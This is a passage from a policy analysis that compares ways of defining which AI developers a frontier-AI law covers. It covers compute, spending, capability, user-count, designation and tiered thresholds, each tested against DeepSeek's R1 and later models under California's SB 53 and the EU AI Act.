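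| Design | Covers DeepSeek at R1's release? | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check? | Harmless small developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line at 3 × 10^24 operations | Yes, narrowly | Before training | Partly | Anyone with about $5 million for a training run, including universities |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Probably not | When it sets its budget | Only with access to its accounts | Almost none |
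| Over $100 million a year on AI research | Plausibly | When it sets its budget | Only with access to its accounts | Well-funded start-ups |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Probably not | After testing the model | Yes, once they have the model | Few |
| Model no more than a year behind the best | Yes | After testing the model | Yes, once they have the model | Potentially anyone who adapts a strong open-weight model |
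| 45 million monthly users in the EU | No | Months after release | Partly | Almost none |
| Designation by a regulator | Not on the day, but possibly within months | When the regulator decides | The regulator does the measuring | Few, if the regulator chooses well |
| Tiers that start at 3 × 10^24 operations | Yes, with light duties | Before training | Partly | The same as for the compute line, at less cost to them |

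### A lower compute line

Training R1, including its base model V3, took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so a threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered it. DeepSeek could have worked this out from its training plan for V3. Outsiders could have made the same estimate from the model's published size and the amount of training text, but only because DeepSeek chose to disclose how much text it used.

This threshold would also cover developers that nobody worries about. At V3's cost per operation, 3 × 10^24 operations cost about $5 million. Apertus, an open model from Swiss public universities, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. That is 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule, nearly twice R1's total. The universities would have had the same duties as DeepSeek, although few people would rank Apertus close to the frontier.

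A line set to catch R1 would also soon have been too high. Pre-training V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. Unless post-training added enough operations to reach the line, it would have missed this better model, which DeepSeek released 15 months after R1.

### Spending by the whole company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the threshold to the company instead of the model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on general models meant to reason or adapt at least as well as a typical person counts. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they say a law could count spending on computing power alone.

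They mainly argue that much of the risk comes from how a company is run. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a hostile state steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A law based on examining models one at a time would miss both. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the institution, rather than with medicines, which change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one by one.

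A company-wide rule also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. DeepSeek called its October 2026 update of V4.1-Flash minor, and under a per-model rule, someone would have to decide whether the update needed its own report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk.

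A threshold based on total spending avoids some of the disputes over training compute, such as whether to count failed runs, synthetic data and the training of V4-Pro's specialist models, because it counts all of them as research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not try their trigger on DeepSeek, which they mention only as one of the companies that reproduced o1's reasoning method. The result depends mainly on what DeepSeek spent in 2024. For a company that uses its own chips, one way to estimate this is to charge it the market rent:

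yearly spending = chips × hours in the year × price per GPU-hour + staff costs

Every row except the first is based on the assumption that the chips ran for all 8,784 hours of 2024. The table uses prices of $2 an hour for Hopper chips and $1 for the older A100s, and includes $40 million for staff, or $250,000 for each of 160 employees. The last two rows use SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion for servers and $900 million for running them, and spread the running costs over four years.

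| What counts as DeepSeek's spending in 2024 | Total with staff | Over $100 million? | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training of V3 and R1 only | $46 million | No | No |
| V3's cluster of 2,048 chips | $76 million | No | No |
| V3's cluster and High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s | $164 million | Yes | No |
| 50,000 Hopper chips at market rent | $918 million | Yes | No |
| SemiAnalysis's figures, with the servers' price spread over four years | $665 million | Yes | No |
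| SemiAnalysis's figures, with all the servers paid for in 2024 | $1.87 billion | Yes | Yes |

With a $1 billion threshold, whether DeepSeek is covered depends more on accounting than on the number of chips. At market rent, DeepSeek would have needed about 54,600 chips to reach the threshold, so even 50,000 would fall short. If the law counts hardware in the year the company pays for it, DeepSeek crosses the threshold once it has paid for about $735 million of servers in 2024, a little under half of SemiAnalysis's total. But the United States stopped exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, so DeepSeek probably paid for any lawfully bought H800s before 2024. Under this rule, a company can fall below the threshold in the year it trains its breakthrough model because it bought the hardware earlier.

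The clause on planned spending could have covered DeepSeek if the company had budgeted $1 billion for 2025, but that seems unlikely because it had not yet raised outside money.

A $100 million threshold would cover a developer using about 3,400 Hopper chips or more. V3's cluster alone was too small, but High-Flyer's A100s would have put DeepSeek over the threshold if DeepSeek had used them full-time. A $100 million threshold could therefore plausibly cover R1, provided the law counts the value of the hardware a developer uses and not only what it buys that year.

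The law would also have to count what High-Flyer paid for. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to split their spending among several companies, and point to existing legal tools against this, such as the common-control tests in banking. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared a founder and had an ordinary funding arrangement, and there was no American law for them to avoid. A common-control test would suit them better than a rule against evasion, because it applies even when nobody has acted in bad faith.

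Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. The totals in the table differ by a factor of 40, while estimates of V3's training compute differ by a factor of two or three. The design's main practical advantage over a revenue test is that a company knows its own budget early. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in 2026. If it planned to spend a seventh of that on research within a calendar year, it would cross the $1 billion line immediately, without waiting for a full year of high sales.

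A $1 billion threshold would cover almost no small developers. It would also exempt a carmaker that experiments with AI, because the money it earns from cars would not count. A $100 million threshold would cover some start-ups soon after they raised money, including the very small teams that Appenzeller describes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach could cover too few companies. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier might help people make biological weapons, and the developers of those models might spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they have no very good answer to this, but they suggest a separate set of rules for the companies behind the frontier, if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also consider restrictions on possessing powerful models, but worry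 about the harm to personal liberty.

A law could also combine a compute threshold with a spending threshold. If it applied only to companies that had trained a model above 10^26 operations and spent a given amount each year, it would miss DeepSeek, as SB 53 does, because DeepSeek's models were below the compute threshold. If meeting either threshold were enough, the spending test could cover DeepSeek however efficiently it trained its models.

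### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures a model's dangerous abilities, which are what a catastrophic-risk law is about. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach promising for that reason, but ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough to use in deciding who has legal duties. They suggest building on the pre-release testing done by the American and British government institutes, and on the danger levels that companies set in their own safety frameworks.

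A test for dangerous capabilities would probably have exempted R1, since no published evaluation found that it could give the kind of help that SB 53 treats as a catastrophic risk. That may be the right result, because a model's lack of dangerous capabilities is a better reason to exempt it than its developer's small number of employees.

The timing of the test is harder to defend. Before release, normally only the developer can run it, and if a bad result brings new duties, the developer has a reason not to. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a serious flaw, because the public relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. They add that dangerous behaviour may appear during training, when it is hardest to measure. Outsiders can easily test an open-weight model, but only after its release.

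Governments can avoid this problem if they get access to the model before its release. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. Six months later, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. They could do the same for DeepSeek's next model if the company agreed.

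### One year behind the best

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by comparison with other systems. A model or system counts if it is general-purpose and scores "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across many benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar definition, but it covers only models, and a model counts if it outperforms everything that has been widely available for at least 12 months.

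R1 would have met this definition easily. It only had to match the best models of January 2024, and DeepSeek compared even V3 with GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. V4-Pro would have met it too, since CAISI estimated its lag at about two or eight months, depending on the benchmarks. If the limit had been six months, whether V4-Pro met the definition would have depended on the choice of benchmarks.

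DeepSeek could not have been certain how well R1 would perform until it had finished and tested the model, but it could have made a good guess because it built R1 to match o1. A law could ask developers to declare in advance whether they expect a model to be no more than a year behind the best, and then to confirm this by testing. Outsiders can repeat general benchmarks more easily than they can count another company's chips.

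The definition would also cover too many others. Someone who makes a small change to R1 has a model that performs about as well as R1. Because Brundage and colleagues include systems as well as models, a start-up that builds an app on a leading company's model may also have a system within a year of the best. They wrote the definition to describe which technology deserves auditing, but a statute would also have to settle which of several companies is responsible. It could cover only those who did a substantial share of the training, as the EU does with its limit for companies that modify models.

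Brundage and colleagues also note that a specialised system can be dangerous in biology while doing badly on general tests, so they suggest additional thresholds for particular risks. They warn that the number of covered systems would change with the pace of progress. They accept that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and give companies more certainty, which helps explain why legislators prefer them. To reduce mistakes, they suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant exemptions quickly.

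### Compute first, capability second

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, propose using compute as an easy first filter and capability evaluations to identify the models the rules should cover. Evaluations are more closely tied to the actual risk, and they stay useful when developers find ways to train with less computing power. The comments appeared on the site of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, but the views are Arnold and Bernardo's own.

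The filter would have to be low to catch DeepSeek's models. At 10^24 operations, it would send V3, R1, V4-Flash and V4-Pro on to the second test. Training a model with that much compute costs about $1.6 million at V3's efficiency, so many companies and some universities would have to run a standard set of tests. Apertus would then probably be exempt. R1 would stay covered if the second test were whether a model was within a year of the best, but would probably be exempt if the test were for dangerous capabilities.

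Under this combination, developers would know before training that they have to test, and only the heavier duties would remain uncertain until they had results. For most small developers, the cost would be the testing. Some tests are cheap to run. AISI, for example, paid about $1.19 for a long hacking attempt with V4-Pro. Expert staff, laboratory studies and secure facilities for biology cost far more, so the law would need to keep the standard set of tests short or have a public institute run it.

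### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act already has a threshold based on user numbers. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, and the threshold is 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

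This rule would not have covered DeepSeek when it released R1, because the app had only just become famous and a monthly average takes time to build up. ChatGPT had been public for almost four years when the Commission designated it, partly because legislators had written the category for search engines and the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot could be one. The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service because it answers prompts partly by searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

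The 45 million figure also counts people who use a service, so it would miss anyone who runs R1 on their own computer or through an American cloud company. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers of open models may not know how widely people use them, so a government would need another way to monitor the market. Download counts would not show how many people use a model, because one download can serve any number of people.

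User counts suit some risks better than others. The duties for ChatGPT cover risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and threats to elections, where harm grows with the size of the audience. The number of ordinary users is a poor guide to the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. The rule does spare small developers almost completely, since even Roblox, a world-famous gaming platform, only just passed the limit with 46.6 million users.

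### Designation by a regulator

The Commission may designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria: the model's size, data, training compute, test results, reach among businesses, kinds of input and output (Prighter, *Annex XIII*), and number of registered end-users (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

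R1 scores high on some of these criteria, with 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and results close to o1's, but its training compute was only a third of the usual threshold. The Act gives no weights for the criteria, so the Commission could have decided either way.

A threshold based on reach might have caught DeepSeek sooner than its own customer numbers suggest. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a developer or someone else has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Microsoft and Amazon, which soon offered R1 on their cloud platforms, have far more European business customers than that. Read literally, "made available" could cover every business that had access to R1 through them, even those that never used it. The Commission might prefer to count only actual users, and reach is in any case only one of seven criteria.

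A Commission spokesman confirmed in 2025 that the AI Office can designate models based on their capabilities, according to Pinsent Masons. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Those criteria fit DeepSeek's later models, from V3.2 onwards, better than they fit R1.

The scientific panel can start the process by alerting the AI Office to a model. Its 60 independent experts serve two-year terms, and their work includes systemic risks and model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel is still new and held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports.

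Even a well-run panel needs evidence, and most of that comes after release. CAISI published results for V4-Pro within a week but took eight months to publish any for R1. A developer can't plan around a decision that hasn't been made, and it may have published the weights before the panel decides. The duties would then apply mainly to later versions and to monitoring the model already in use. They would still be of some use in DeepSeek's case because it releases new models often.

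Designation handles small developers better than any fixed number, because the regulator can decide not to designate Apertus. But a regulator could also use that discretion to protect local companies or punish a foreign rival, and a Chinese model would be an obvious target. Published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that risk but slow the decision.

### Duties that rise in tiers

A legislature can also cover small developers but ask less of them. Arnold and Bernardo argue that disputes about where to set a threshold often go on too long when different duties would solve the problem. For example, they suggest asking smaller companies for certain reports without requiring the evaluations that large companies must do.

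For DeepSeek, the requirements of the lowest tier matter as much as its threshold. If California had started SB 53's lower tier at 3 × 10^24 operations, the law would have covered R1, but the state would have learned little about the model's risks.

A more useful version might have three tiers:

- Above 3 × 10^24 operations, the developer runs a short standard test for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and sends the results to the state before release.
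- If the results are worrying, or the model is within a year of the best, the developer also arranges an outside evaluation and waits for the results before publishing the weights.
- If the company also has large resources, it has to maintain a full risk framework and pay for regular audits.

R1 would have been in the first tier and, because it was so close to o1, in the second. DeepSeek would have had to delay the release for an evaluation that probably would have found little. That delay is a real drawback, and an American start-up with an equally good model would have faced it too. DeepSeek would have had the same duties for V4-Pro, and the case for them would have been stronger.

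The tiers would have the same weaknesses as the tests they use. V4-Flash would still have fallen just below the first tier's threshold if only its pre-training were counted, and the second tier would depend on a fair choice of benchmarks. But a small developer included by mistake would face only a short test, while under a single threshold a misclassified developer would face either every duty or none.

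Arnold and Bernardo also discuss complete exemptions for groups such as small businesses, fragile start-ups and developers of open-source models. An exemption for open models would have exempted DeepSeek from all the rules, regardless of R1's capabilities or the company's wealth. Arnold and Bernardo consider current open-source systems clearly beneficial on balance, but want the state to be able to withdraw the exemption if evidence shows that such systems materially increase a specific risk.

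They also suggest exempting a model from its duties later, for example if it has been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. This would suit a law that covers too many small developers at first. With open-weight models, it works best for duties such as reporting. The state could excuse R1 from further reports after a year in which it didn't contribute to the risk, but it could not use that year's record to decide whether DeepSeek should have tested R1 before release.

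### How legislatures revise thresholds

Arnold and Bernardo think thresholds are necessary, but that updating them may be the most important part of an AI law. They accept that any number is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which people accept even though driving at 66 is hardly more dangerous. They currently prefer a compute threshold combined with other measures to a threshold based on the developer. Training runs differ so much in size that developers can usually tell whether they are over a compute threshold, and they can't easily evade it. More training also generally produces a better model, even when two models use the same amount of compute to answer.

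They expect every such threshold to go out of date. It may come to cover large models that have proved manageable and miss small models that have become dangerous. DeepSeek is an example of the second problem. They propose reviewing the threshold often, which many legislators resist because companies want to plan ahead, agencies might extend their powers too far, and state agencies may lack the necessary expertise.

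Arnold and Bernardo think a well-written law can deal with these concerns. It can set the dates and procedure for reviews, assign them to a competent body with enough money and data, and require public notice. It can also limit future changes through a purpose clause. In their example, updates may cover only the most advanced models in at least one domain, or models that materially and substantially increase a given risk.

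According to one account, the final draft of SB 1047 had no way to update its scope apart from an adjustment for inflation. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a state board that would have adopted regulations to update which models the bill covered. The governor vetoed the bill, so it never took effect.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The September 2025 amendments removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee. Instead, the Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

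The California Department of Technology's first report is due by 1 January 2027. The Department says it accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. The report cannot change the law by itself. If the legislature passed a bill based on it in 2027, the new definitions would normally take effect in January 2028, three years after R1's release.

The Department has some room to recommend changes that would matter for DeepSeek. The law requires it to keep "large frontier developer" focused on companies that are "well-resourced", and revenue is only one sign of that. It could recommend also counting money raised from investors or yearly research spending. By that standard, DeepSeek was large by mid-2026, before its sales for the year had passed $500 million. The change would still not affect DeepSeek until it trained a model above the compute threshold.

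The instructions for "frontier model" and "frontier developer" are narrower, because both definitions must stay at the frontier. This matches the first half of Arnold and Bernardo's purpose clause, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the second half, which would let the state add a model behind the frontier if it substantially increases a risk.

The Department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training or release, and that outsiders can verify. The first two criteria favour compute thresholds, while the third favours capability tests. Designation fits poorly with the first two, so the Department would struggle to recommend it even if it thought the EU's system worked.

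Federal law could change these recommendations. The Department has to follow a definition that Congress or a federal agency has adopted, to the extent it is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The Frontier Act, Representative Trahan's federal bill, would look back over 36 months, which in January 2025 would have covered DeepSeek's whole existence. But a longer period would help catch DeepSeek only if the test measured something the company had, and in 2023 and 2024 it had a lot of computing power but few sales. If Congress passed the bill, California would have a reason to reconsider its one-year revenue test.

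The EU can act faster because it does not have to wait for a new law. Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act requires the Commission to update the Act's thresholds when changes in technology make it necessary. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the compute test. It has had these powers while DeepSeek has released several models below or close to the threshold, so having the power to revise a threshold does not guarantee that the Commission will use it.

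A legislature that uses a single threshold has to choose between raising it, because more models cross it each year, and lowering it to cover efficient developers such as DeepSeek. If it instead used a low compute threshold followed by a capability test, it could leave the compute threshold where it is and raise the capability standard for the heavier duties as the best models improve.
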